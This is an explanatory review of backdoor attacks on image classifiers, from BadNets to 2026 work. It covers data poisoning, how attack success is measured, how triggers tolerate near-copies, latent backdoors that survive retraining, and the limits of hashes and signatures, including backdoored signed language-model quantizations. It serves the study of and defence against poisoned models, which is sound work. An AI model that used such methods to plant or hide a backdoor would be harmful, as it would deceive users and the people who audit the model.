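# How image backdoors respond to near-copies of their trigger, from BadNets (2017) to 2026

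## Backdoors, triggers and what counts as a similar trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures about as well as any other classifier, but when a picture contains the trigger, such as a small white square in one corner or a yellow sticker on a road sign, it returns a label that the attacker chose in advance. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits and street signs, and many papers on attacks and defences have followed.

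In most of that literature, the attacker puts one pattern in one place on the training images, and the experimenter tests the finished model with the same pattern in the same place. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, called this a "static" trigger and noted that most existing attacks used it. In practice, software compresses and resizes pictures, and cameras catch a sticker at an angle, so the pattern that reaches the model may be fainter, larger or a few pixels off. Researchers have to test how much of this variation a backdoor tolerates, and the answer depends a good deal on how they measure success and similarity.

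### How poisoned images implant a backdoor

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier computes one score per class from these numbers and outputs the class with the highest score. The neural networks in this literature compute the scores in layers, and many adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what each layer does. Most are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image and combine the results into larger shapes in later layers.

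Training sets the network's weights using images with known labels. The training program runs a batch of images through the network and computes a loss, a number that rises as the network's scores get further from the correct labels. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. After many passes through the data the loss is low, and the trainer checks the model's accuracy on validation images that were not used in training.

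This procedure reinforces any pattern that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the object in the picture, and data poisoning exploits this. The attacker draws the trigger on some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class, the label the attacker wants for triggered images. Suppose a white square appears on 5% of the training images and all of these are labelled "aeroplane". Weights that detect the square and raise the aeroplane score lower the loss on the poisoned images and barely change it on the rest, which have no square. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, split the total loss, which ordinary training minimises, into a sum over clean images and a sum over poisoned images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe the result as one network with two tasks, where the trigger switches it from the original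 task to the attacker's.

An attacker can implant a backdoor without changing labels, but changing them is easier. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) studies poisoned images whose labels still look right to a human, and *Narcissus* (2022) reports that poisoning only images of the target class is much harder.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Papers calculate it slightly differently. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the full training set, so a nominal 10% is about 9.1% of the final set. *SoK* replaced clean images with poisoned ones, which leaves the size of the set unchanged.

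### Attack success rate and its floor

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants it to stay high, because a buyer who checks the model on clean validation images will then find nothing wrong. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. (Some papers report the error on triggered images against the attacker's labels instead. For an attack with one target class that is simply 100% minus the ASR.)

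A model with no backdoor can still have an ASR well above zero. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran images with triggers through clean models and measured an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 1% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.5% on TinyImageNet (200 classes). This is probably because the test set includes images from the target class, most of which the classifier labels correctly. The paper describes the values as close to random chance, but a trained classifier doesn't guess at random.

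If a dataset has k classes of equal size and a clean model with accuracy a spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes, images of the target class contribute a/k to the ASR. Misclassified images of the other classes contribute (1 − a)/k, so the floor is 1/k whatever the accuracy. If the experimenter leaves out images of the target class, the floor drops to (1 − a)/(k − 1). For a CIFAR-10 model with 79% accuracy, like one of the clean models in that study, this is about 2.3% rather than 10%. Real errors are not spread evenly, so a target class that resembles other classes will have a somewhat higher floor.

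Papers use both conventions. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) count only test images from outside the target class. *Narcissus* does the same for most attacks, but it counts only source-class images for attacks that turn one particular source class into the target. *SoK* measures ASR over a fully triggered test set, and its failed attacks score near 10% on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 9.8% on MNIST for a model whose training trigger had zero opacity, which is about one digit's share of the test images.

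This matters mainly for weak triggers, which score near the floor, and much less when the ASR is 99%. If the count includes the target class, a faint copy of a trigger that converts 20% of the CIFAR-10 images from other classes will have an ASR of roughly 28%. By the same count, an ASR of 12% is a failure on CIFAR-10 but a clear effect on CIFAR-100.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) treats the trigger as a key and adds a measure of how often a wrong key also works, counting only images from outside the target class. This bears directly on how exactly a trigger must be matched. The ideal rate is 0%, since an attacker may not want other people to set off the backdoor. For face recognition, the paper accepts a prediction only when the model gives it a probability above 0.85, but it drops this condition for wrong keys, so the rates for right and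 wrong keys are not quite comparable.

### The ways a trigger can change

The training trigger is the exact pattern on the poisoned images. A near-copy is a changed version that a person would take for the same pattern. An alternative trigger looks unlike the training trigger but still activates the backdoor. The 2026 paper by Abad and colleagues formally defines an alternative trigger more loosely, as any transformation that differs from the original and leads to the same region of the network's internal activations. That definition would include a patch moved one pixel to the left, so the distinction between near-copies and alternative triggers has to depend on what people see.

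Near-copies differ from the training trigger in several ways:

- Strength and size. Lin and colleagues define trigger intensity as the magnitude of the change to the original image. Depending on the trigger, the dial may be the opacity of a patch, its area in pixels, the amplitude of a wave pattern added to the image, or the severity of a warp.
- Position and angle. The pattern keeps its look and moves or turns.
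- Processing. JPEG compression, downsampling and noise removal alter the trigger along with everything around it. Nobody need intend this, since such steps are routine when people send or prepare images.
- Printing and photography. Lighting, perspective and distance all vary at once, usually without anyone recording by how much.
- Redrawing. A different picture of a flower replaces the original flower. There is no obvious dial here, and "how different" is largely a matter of opinion.

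A trigger's strength can mean its strength in training or at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) points out that the attacker can choose the training strength freely, while circumstances limit the test-time strength (a sticker has to fit on the stop sign). An experiment on near-copies trains with one setting and tests with another. *SoK* instead varied the trigger's size, position and colour from one model to the next, across 11,120 backdoored models. In one of its comparisons, the ASR of a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, rose from 40% to more than 90% when the trigger grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height. This is evidence about which triggers a network picks up in training, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on the 8% patch would respond to the 6% one.

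### Pixel distance and what a viewer notices

The obvious way to measure similarity is to compare two images pixel by pixel. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single pixel. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the squared maximum pixel value divided by the mean squared difference. Its unit is the decibel, and a higher value means the images are more alike.

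In a simple example, a black image with pixel value 0 contains a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels with value 1. Shifting the patch one pixel to the right turns three pixels black on its left edge and three white on its right, so six pixels change by 1 and the L2 distance from the original image is √6, or about 2.45. Fading the patch to 70% opacity changes nine pixels by 0.3, for a distance of √0.81, or 0.9. Deleting the patch changes nine pixels by 1, for a distance of √9, or 3. The table adds a diagonal shift and gives the PSNR for a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels.

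| Change to the patch | Pixels that change | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded to 70% opacity | 9 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 31.0 dB |
| Shifted one pixel right | 6 | 2.45 | 1 | 22.3 dB |
| Removed | 9 | 3.00 | 1 | 20.6 dB |
| Shifted one pixel right and one down | 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 20.1 dB |

The L2 distance of the shift to the right is 82% of that of the removal, even though a viewer would barely notice the shift and would almost certainly notice the removal. The diagonal shift is further from the original in L2 distance than a blank image is. The L-infinity distance is the same for both shifts and the removal. For images of a fixed size, PSNR is the L2 distance on a different scale, so it ranks the four changes in the same order.

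This matters for claims of the form "the backdoor tolerates any change up to distance r". If r is large enough to include the one-pixel shift, it also includes the patch at about 18% opacity. An r large enough for the diagonal shift even includes the image with no trigger, which no useful backdoor responds to.

Two other measures are designed to reflect human perception more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images. Scores range from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a network trained on ordinary photographs and measures how far apart the internal activations are. Identical images score 0. In the 2026 paper, Abad and colleagues cite 0.5 as the score above which people are generally thought to perceive a difference.

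LPIPS and SSIM disagree when computed between clean images and the same images with a trigger. On CIFAR-10, a white 3 by 3 patch scored 0.018 on LPIPS, and a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image at 20% opacity scored 0.019. On SSIM, the patch scored 0.942 and the blend 0.495. An opaque white square is plainly visible on most photographs, so an LPIPS of 0.018, though far below the supposed threshold of perception, is weak evidence of whether a person would spot the trigger.

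Those scores measure how conspicuous a trigger is, not how closely a near-copy resembles the training trigger. SSIM is symmetric, so deleting the patch from the triggered image also gives a score of 0.942. A score of 0.94 between a triggered image and a supposed near-copy could therefore mean that the trigger is gone, because the unchanged background dominates any average over the whole image.

No single number can measure whether a person would see two triggers as the same pattern. When Abad and colleagues formally assume that a trigger survives small disturbances, they deliberately leave the distance measure unspecified, because a change that is small by one measure may be large by another. It is safer to state the change itself (one pixel right, 70% opacity) and use distances as a supplement.

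### The activation region

The activation region is the set of trigger variants that still work. To define it, let s stand for a trigger setting, such as an opacity, a position or a combination of several dials, and let S be the set of all settings under study. Write T(s, x) for the image x with the trigger applied at setting s, f for the model and t for the target class. Then

ASR(s) = the share of test images x, from outside class t, for which f(T(s, x)) = t

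and, for a chosen threshold τ,

A(τ) = { s in S : ASR(s) > τ }.

The region shrinks as τ rises, so its size is meaningful only if the threshold is given. The threshold also has to be above the floor, or the region could include settings with no visible trigger. ASR is an average over images, so a setting in A(50%) may fail on nearly half of them.

The attacker's own idea of the trigger may be quite different from this set. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define triggered inputs with a function that returns 1 if an image has the backdoor feature and 0 if it does not. Standard poisoning trains the network on clean images and images with the training trigger, but not on images with half-strength or displaced triggers, so nothing in the loss directly fixes the output for those. Testing is the only way to find out how the network responds to them, because that response is a by-product of training.

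One can draw the region in three spaces. The first is the space of trigger settings, which has a few named dimensions, such as opacity and horizontal position. A one-pixel shift is a small change in this space. Most experiments on near-copies use it, but it includes only the variations the experimenter thought of, so it usually excludes alternative triggers.

Pixel space contains every possible image and has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Fading a blended trigger moves the image along a straight line in this space, because the blended image is (1 − α) times the original plus α times the pattern, where α is the opacity. Moving a patch to another position produces a distant point. Trigger inversion searches pixel space for a small pattern that makes a finished model assign most images to one class, and it can find patterns nobody planned. However, models without any backdoor also have adversarial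 examples, which are images with small calculated changes that cause a wrong answer, so a pattern that leads to the target class may exploit one of these weaknesses rather than a backdoor.

Feature space is the space of the network's internal activations, where each image is again a point. In the ResNet-18 that Abad and colleagues used in 2026, the layer they examined has 512 dimensions. Many different pixel patterns can map to the same point in this space, which is why alternative triggers can exist. Whether a shifted patch lands close to the original depends on what the network learned. The backdoor region has no settled definition in feature space. Abad and colleagues first describe it as a subset of the points that the final layer assigns to the target class, and later equate it with all of them. Under the second definition, every correctly classified photograph of the target class lies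 inside the backdoor region, with or without a trigger.

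## The BadNets experiments on digits and street signs

Gu and colleagues investigated whether a company that trains a network for a customer could hide a second behaviour in it. In their scenario, the customer chooses the architecture (how many layers the network has and how large they are) and accepts the trained network only if it does well on validation images. The customer would notice if the attacker added a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer when the trigger is present. The attacker therefore has to get the same behaviour from the original layers by changing only their weights.

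Training on poisoned images produced backdoored networks for both handwritten digits and street signs. These results are strong evidence that a backdoor can work nearly every time and leave clean accuracy almost intact, but much weaker evidence about how closely an image has to match the trigger.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST digits are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Trained on clean data, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly. Gu and colleagues used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

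In the single-target attack, the trigger makes the network label one chosen digit as another. Ten digits with nine wrong labels each make 90 such attacks, and the team tried all 90 with the single-pixel trigger. On clean images, the worst backdoored network's error was 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's. The 2019 journal version by Gu and colleagues gives a range of 0.45% to 0.67% for the backdoored networks, against 0.5% for the clean one. On triggered images, the highest error against the attacker's labels was 0.09%, for 1s that were supposed to become 5s. This error amounts to one image, since MNIST's standard test set has 1,135 images of the digit 1. The ASR was therefore at least 99.91% in all 90 attacks.

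The all-to-all attack raises every digit by one, so that a triggered 3 becomes a 4. The network can't learn one answer for the trigger, because it still has to recognise the digit. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images, slightly below the clean network's 0.50%. The digit 9 had the highest error, 0.99% both with and without the trigger. That suggests that many of the remaining failures are ordinary misreadings of the digit rather than missed triggers. However, the two error rates differed for the digit 2, at 0.29% without the trigger and 0.78% with it.

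The team also tested the attacks with 10%, 33% and 50% of the images poisoned. Poisoning more images reduced errors on triggered digits and increased them on clean ones, but the attack already worked at 10%. For some of the attacks, they had to change training settings, such as how far the weights move at each step, to get the training error to settle. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data couldn't make those changes, because they require control of the training.

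All of these tests used the same trigger as in training, in the same corner of the image. BadNets reports no results for a dimmer pixel or one shifted a few pixels to the left.

### Street signs

The street-sign experiments used Faster R-CNN, a network that takes in a whole road scene, proposes boxes that might contain an object, and classifies what is in each box. The data were 8,612 images from car-mounted cameras, with US signs grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues trained two backdoored networks for each trigger, one that classified stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs and one that assigned any sign with the trigger to a random wrong class.

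BadNets made its poisoned images by pasting the trigger onto existing photographs. The dataset includes a bounding box for each sign, an upright rectangle that marks the sign's location. BadNets used this box to place the trigger and scale it in proportion to the sign. The box doesn't record the sign's angle, so a pasted square stayed upright even on a sign that leaned or faced partly away from the camera.

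The scaling matters for near-copies because the network trained on many sizes of the trigger. UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, the main release of this data, has signs from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels. If the square took up a fifth of the sign's width (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would be about one pixel wide on the smallest sign and 33 pixels wide on the largest. The network had to recognise the trigger across that range, but it never trained on a square that was unusually large or small for its sign.

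The effect of colour is less clear because some of the dataset's images are greyscale. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014), in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, counted only 3,156 colour examples among the 7,855 annotated signs of the main release. Gu and colleagues do not say how the yellow square appeared on the greyscale images. If it stayed yellow, it was the only colour in those images. If it turned grey, the network learned a grey trigger as well as the yellow one, and might then respond to a recoloured square that it would otherwise ignore.

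The table gives the results for the attack on stop signs, in percent. The last column comes from a later run that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published with their code. That run used a slightly different implementation and a different split between training and test images.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Same measure, later run |
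|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0 | 88.3 | not reported | under 1.5 |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 91.9 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 | 92.1 |

The later run includes a control that the paper lacks for this attack. A clean network classified fewer than 1.5% of the stop signs with the trigger as speed limits, so the trigger rarely causes this error unless the network was trained on poisoned images.

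In the original figures, overall clean accuracy barely changed for two of the triggers, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell for all three, by 12 points with the bomb trigger. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. In the later run, the bomb network scored 84.1% on speed-limit signs and the clean network 83.3%, so the original drop was probably a chance result of one training run rather than a regular effect of the backdoor.

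For the random-target attack, the paper gives results with the yellow square and includes the clean network's accuracy on triggered signs as a control. The clean network's accuracy fell from 90.0% without the square to 82.0% with it, perhaps because the square covers part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%, and the backdoor accounts for the difference between 82.0% and 1.3%. An accuracy this low also means that the backdoored network still distinguishes the three classes of sign, because a network that gave every triggered image the same label would sometimes be right. The drop in accuracy on clean images was larger in this attack, at 3.6 points, though the paper calls it marginal.

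In the journal version, Gu and colleagues note that the attack succeeded for every sticker pattern they tried. They trained separate networks for each pattern, so this result shows which patterns a network can learn as a trigger. They report no test of whether a network trained with the flower sticker also responds to the bomb sticker or to a different flower.

### The photographed stop sign

The only trigger in the paper that differs from the pasted ones is a real Post-it note. Gu and colleagues stuck a standard yellow one on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and ran the photograph through a backdoored network. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The journal version describes this as the first physical demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic sign detection.

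The photograph shows that the network had not tied its response to the exact pixel values of the pasted square. The pasted images couldn't show this, because a pasted square has clean edges and the same yellow in sunshine and shade. The real paper took on the light of the scene and turned with the sign, and the camera added blur and noise, but the backdoor still worked.

It is hard to tell from one photograph how often the attack would succeed on others like it. The 95% is the probability the network assigned to its answer for this image, not a success rate over many photographs. By the usual statistical standard, one success in one attempt excludes only true success rates below 5%. The paper also doesn't report how the network classified the same sign without the note, or how a clean network classified the same photograph. Given the control figure of under 1.5% on pasted squares, it would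 be surprising if the note had nothing to do with the result, but those two checks would have settled whether it did.

The note was about as close to the training trigger as a physical object could be. The team tested a yellow Post-it, and the squares pasted into the training images imitated one in colour, shape, size and position. They report no tests with a pink note, a round sticker or a note at the top of the sign. Later studies photographed physical triggers under more varied conditions.

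### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues also examined how the MNIST networks detect the trigger. The first layer of each network has 16 convolutional filters, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights that gives a high output where the image resembles it. The team drew these filters as pictures for all-to-all networks with the single-pixel and the pattern trigger, and found some in each that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger.

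This evidence comes from pictures of weights, and it doesn't show how much the trigger can change before the detector fails. A filter responds in proportion to the brightness under it, so a pixel at half brightness would produce a weaker response, and later layers determine whether that is enough to activate the backdoor. The network applies the same filter everywhere, so the first layer also responds to a lone bright pixel in other positions. The next layers average neighbouring positions and shrink the image to a 4 by 4 grid before the fully connected layers make the decision. That is some reason to expect the backdoor to work when the trigger shifts by one pixel, but less so when it moves to the opposite corner.

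The team found no such filters in the first layer of the street-sign networks. They attribute this partly to signs, and hence triggers, appearing in the dataset at many scales and angles, so that the network may have to build its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes. This explanation fits their method well for scale but less well for angle, because the pasted triggers did not turn with the signs.

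BadNets found trigger-specific neurons in the last of the street-sign network's five convolutional layers by comparing the layer's average activations on clean and triggered images. In the random-target network, the difference between the two averages revealed three distinct groups of neurons. The paper reports that these were active if and only if the trigger was present, and that the trigger did not affect the other neurons. The same neurons still responded to the trigger after the network's final layers were retrained on Swedish signs.

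So the finished network does contain something like the separate trigger detector that the attacker could not openly attach. But the "if and only if" is based only on comparing the neurons' average activity on images with the full trigger and on images with none. The paper doesn't plot their activity against, say, the trigger's opacity or colour, which would show how sharply the detector distinguishes the trigger from near-copies.

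### Why the training data leave the boundary open

The network is trained only on images without the trigger, which have their true labels, and images with the exact trigger, which have labels the attacker chose. Two networks can therefore fit the training data equally well but respond to near-copies of the trigger in completely different ways.

A small calculation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that a network scores a clean stop sign higher as "stop" than as "speed limit", with a lead of 4 to 8 points depending on the image. Suppose also that its trigger neurons add points to the speed-limit score, 20 when the yellow square is fully opaque and 0 when there is no square. The label flips as soon as the added points exceed the lead. Now compare two possible detectors, writing α for the opacity of the square:

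- A gradual detector adds 20α points. Signs with the smallest lead flip at 20% opacity, and those with the largest at 40%.
- An abrupt detector adds nothing up to 70% opacity and then climbs steadily to 20 points, following 20(α − 0.7)/0.3. Signs flip between 76% and 82% opacity.

If the leads are spread evenly between 4 and 8, the ASR passes 50% at an opacity of 30% for the gradual detector and 79% for the abrupt one, so the gradual detector's activation region is more than three times as wide. Yet the two networks give identical scores on every training image, because the trigger's opacity in those images is always 0 or 100%. Their loss, clean accuracy and ASR on the exact trigger are the same, so none of the figures that the BadNets paper reports would differ between them.

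Clean training images can narrow the range of inputs that activate the backdoor, but only where they resemble the trigger. In MNIST, the corner that holds the trigger is always dark in clean images. This rules out accidental activations, but it also means that no clean image can show the network the difference between the trigger and another bright mark in the same place. A detector for anything bright in the corner fits the data as well as a detector for the single trigger pixel at its exact brightness. With the pattern trigger, the network could rely on some of the pattern's pixels and ignore the rest.

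The street signs constrain the network a little more. US warning signs are yellow diamonds, so the clean data contain plenty of yellow that must not lead to a speed-limit label. A network that treated all yellow as the trigger would misclassify those signs, which would raise its training loss. But the rule "a stop sign with something yellow near the bottom" would still fit the training data, and so would much narrower rules.

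Where the training data don't determine how a backdoored classifier responds to a near-copy of its trigger, the response depends on the architecture and training procedure. There is evidence that patches very different from the training trigger can also activate the backdoor. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) built new patches that worked on BadNets-style classifiers without using the original trigger, and found that their method did not break clean classifiers in the same way. This makes it seem more plausible that the response weakens gradually as a patch departs from the trigger, or is even less selective, than that only an exact copy works. But it doesn't give the distance at which a particular near-copy stops working.

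Gu and colleagues did not systematically test near-copies, and their claims did not require it. Their formal definition of the attack requires a changed output on inputs with the attacker's chosen property and good accuracy on the customer's validation images. A network whose backdoor also responded to a pink square would meet both conditions. Most later papers kept the same basic design. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) object that a high ASR in such tests mainly measures the response to the exact trigger. Abad and colleagues object similarly to how researchers evaluate defences.

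BadNets trained three networks to misread stop signs as speed-limit signs, each with a different sticker as the trigger. Running each network on the other two stickers would have given six new success rates without any further training. The paper could also have tested the single-pixel MNIST network on the corner pattern. These tests would have given a first answer about how the backdoors respond to triggers they weren't trained on.

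## Outsourced training, reused models and supply-chain risk

For their attacks on digits and US street signs, Gu and colleagues assumed that a user with too little computing power outsources all the training to the attacker. They also considered transfer learning, in which a user downloads a trained network from a public repository and retrains part of it for a new task. Transfer learning is popular because the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and simple shapes that are useful for most tasks, so a few hours of retraining can replace weeks of training from scratch.

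A dishonest trainer has much more power than the publisher of a poisoned model. The trainer knows the task and can poison images, change the training settings or even set weights by hand. The publisher loses control once the user downloads the model, never sees the new training images and may not know which classes the new model will have. The publisher therefore has a more modest goal, which is for the trigger to make the retrained model classify images differently from an honestly trained one. Abad and colleagues add a scenario in which the attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset, and the victim implants the backdoor by training on it normally.

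### Why clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

In both BadNets scenarios, the user checks the model on validation images. The attacker never sees these images but doesn't need to, because poisoning barely lowers accuracy on clean images. A user who outsources training may set the minimum accuracy based on experience with similar tasks, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract.

Validation accuracy is measured on images without the trigger, so the network's response to the trigger doesn't affect it. Even if 5 of 10,000 validation images happened to show a sign with a yellow note, and the network misclassified all five because of the note, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. Accuracy can easily differ by more than that between two training runs without a backdoor.

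The check is even weaker for a downloaded model. Testing it on its original task misses a backdoor for the same reason. After retraining, the user has no honestly trained version to compare it with, and a loss of a few points of accuracy looks like the normal result of adapting a model to a new task. Testing on more clean images won't help in either scenario, so the user has to search for a trigger, for example by trigger inversion.

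### The transfer from US to Swedish signs

To test the reuse scenario, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US street-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The Swedish data have five classes instead of three, so they enlarged the output layer and trained all three fully connected layers from scratch, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. As a baseline, they did the same with a US network trained without a backdoor. The table gives the results in percent and the differences in percentage points.

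| US network before retraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Trigger neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| Trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Trigger neurons amplified 50 times | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| Trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

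Without amplification, the backdoored network was slightly more accurate on clean signs than the honestly trained one, so a user would have had good reason to keep it. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honestly trained network's by 2.5, so the backdoor itself accounts for roughly 11 points of the drop.

This attack is much weaker than the one on US signs, where the random-target network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The likely reason is that no Swedish training image contained the trigger. The trigger neurons were mostly inactive during retraining, so the new layers had little opportunity to learn a particular response to them. When the trigger appears, these neurons disrupt the later layers without pushing the output towards a class the attacker chose.

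The averages also leave out large differences between classes. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by more than 22 points on mandatory signs and on warning signs, but by only 8 on prohibitory signs. The clean network also lost 17 points on warning signs, so much of the drop there probably comes from the sticker covering the sign or making it harder to recognize.

The BadNets abstract reports an average accuracy drop of 25% for this scenario, apparently from the network with trigger neurons amplified 20 times. That network's accuracy on triggered signs is 45.1%, which is 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. By the same comparison, the unamplified network is 8.6 points worse than the honest one. The paper also reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but the figures in its table give a drop of 4.4 points from the honest baseline.

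Amplifying the trigger neurons provides some indirect evidence about near-copies. Gu and colleagues multiplied these neurons' input weights before the retraining, and clean accuracy fell steadily as the multiplier rose, reaching 59.4% at a factor of 100. Clean accuracy should not have changed if ordinary signs had no effect on the neurons, so ordinary Swedish signs seem to excite them a little or bring them close to activation. This casts some doubt on the claim that the neurons respond if and only if the trigger is present.

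An amplified detector should also respond to fainter triggers. The gradual detector in the earlier calculation flipped signs at 20% to 40% trigger opacity. If its response became 20 times as strong and nothing else changed, it would flip the same signs at 1% to 2%. Gu and colleagues did not test this on the Swedish network, where retraining the final layers could have offset some of the effect.

### Backdoors designed to survive retraining

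Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, showed that a backdoor can survive retraining almost intact and still make the model predict a specific target class. Their "latent" backdoor links the trigger to activations in a layer that users normally leave unchanged, rather than to an output label. At that layer, an image with the trigger produces nearly the same activations as a real image of the target class, so any layers the user trains on top will tend to treat the two alike.

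A backdoor's target doesn't have to be a class in the published model. A face-recognition model could contain a backdoor targeting a person who isn't yet one of its classes, which would become active when a company retrains the model to add that person. Testing the published model's labels can't reveal the attack, because the target doesn't have a label yet.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. The ASR after retraining was 96.6% for digits and 100% for the other three. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with a backdoor-free starting model on three of the tasks, but on faces it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. Yao and colleagues call this comparable, though a user who knew what accuracy to expect might well have noticed the drop.

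The attack's success depends on which layers the user retrains. Yao and colleagues placed the backdoor at layer 14 of 16 in the face-recognition model, and the ASR dropped to 0% whenever retraining changed an earlier layer. People often use transfer learning because they have too few images to train a whole network, so retraining earlier layers to remove the backdoor may be impractical. In the same test, clean accuracy fell as retraining covered more layers.

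Retraining the entire model on clean images is no longer a dependable remedy. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors against such retraining in *Poison-then-Hide*. Earlier attacks often fell to an ASR of 1% to 3%, while their new attack reached up to 97%. In one test, they planted the backdoor in a ResNet-50 using one collection of aerial photographs, then fully retrained the model on another. The trigger still made the model classify 94.1% of the test images as "parking lot", compared with 5.4% for the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues.

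Jin and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only images from outside the target class on which the trigger changed the model's answer to the target. On the aerial photographs, this rate is 87.5% for the new attack and 0.1% for the latent one. The two measures differ more in their test on tissue images, which has two classes, tumour and no tumour. With "no tumour" as the target, the latent backdoor had an apparent ASR of 57.0% but changed the answer on only 1.9% of the tumour images. The new attack had an ASR of 91.9% and changed the answer on 71.8% of the tumour images.

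The new attack requires the attacker to anticipate the user's task and collect similar images, and the paper makes no claim about unrelated tasks. Most of the defences it tested did not reliably eliminate the backdoor.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that a backdoor's location within the model also matters in models that control robots. After users retrained the models, backdoors in parts that retraining barely changes had an average ASR of 95.3%, compared with 10.8% for backdoors in parts that it changes a lot.

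These backdoors may not tolerate the same changes as a yellow square, because Yao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both computed a special pattern to serve as the trigger. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns on traffic signs instead, the ASR stayed below 20%. The choice of pattern therefore matters a lot when implanting the backdoor, but this test didn't measure how far the finished trigger can change before it stops working.

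### What a hash or signature proves

In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how easily a poisoned model could reach users through the Caffe Model Zoo, which they describe as the most popular repository of trained networks at the time. It listed 39 models, mostly for image recognition. A typical entry linked to a page with a download address and a SHA1 hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file should change the hash, so users can check a download by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one. Caffe's download script did this automatically.

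However, 22 of the linked pages gave no hash. The published hash for Network in Network, a popular model, did not match the file. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. But a malicious replacement would have produced the same mismatch, and users would probably have overlooked that too. Conversion scripts also let people use the Zoo's models in TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks, so a poisoned model could have spread beyond Caffe.

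A matching hash proves that the file is the one that somebody hashed. A digital signature adds evidence of who hashed it. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore, an open signing system, hashes a model and then signs the hash. The user's software checks the file against the signature and the publisher's claimed identity.

Neither check shows that the trainer was honest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), verification confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended. A trainer who has implanted a backdoor can still hash and sign the model, and both checks will pass. Signing therefore helps against someone who replaces an honest company's model on its way to the user, but not against the dishonest trainer in the outsourcing scenario.

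Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe a related gap for language models. Many people run compressed versions that third parties make from the original weights, and a dishonest third party can validly sign a backdoored version. Anyone could expose this by repeating the compression and comparing the files, but none of the 198 popular repositories in the study recorded everything needed to do so. A perfect match would show only that the compression was honest, because repeating it would also reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

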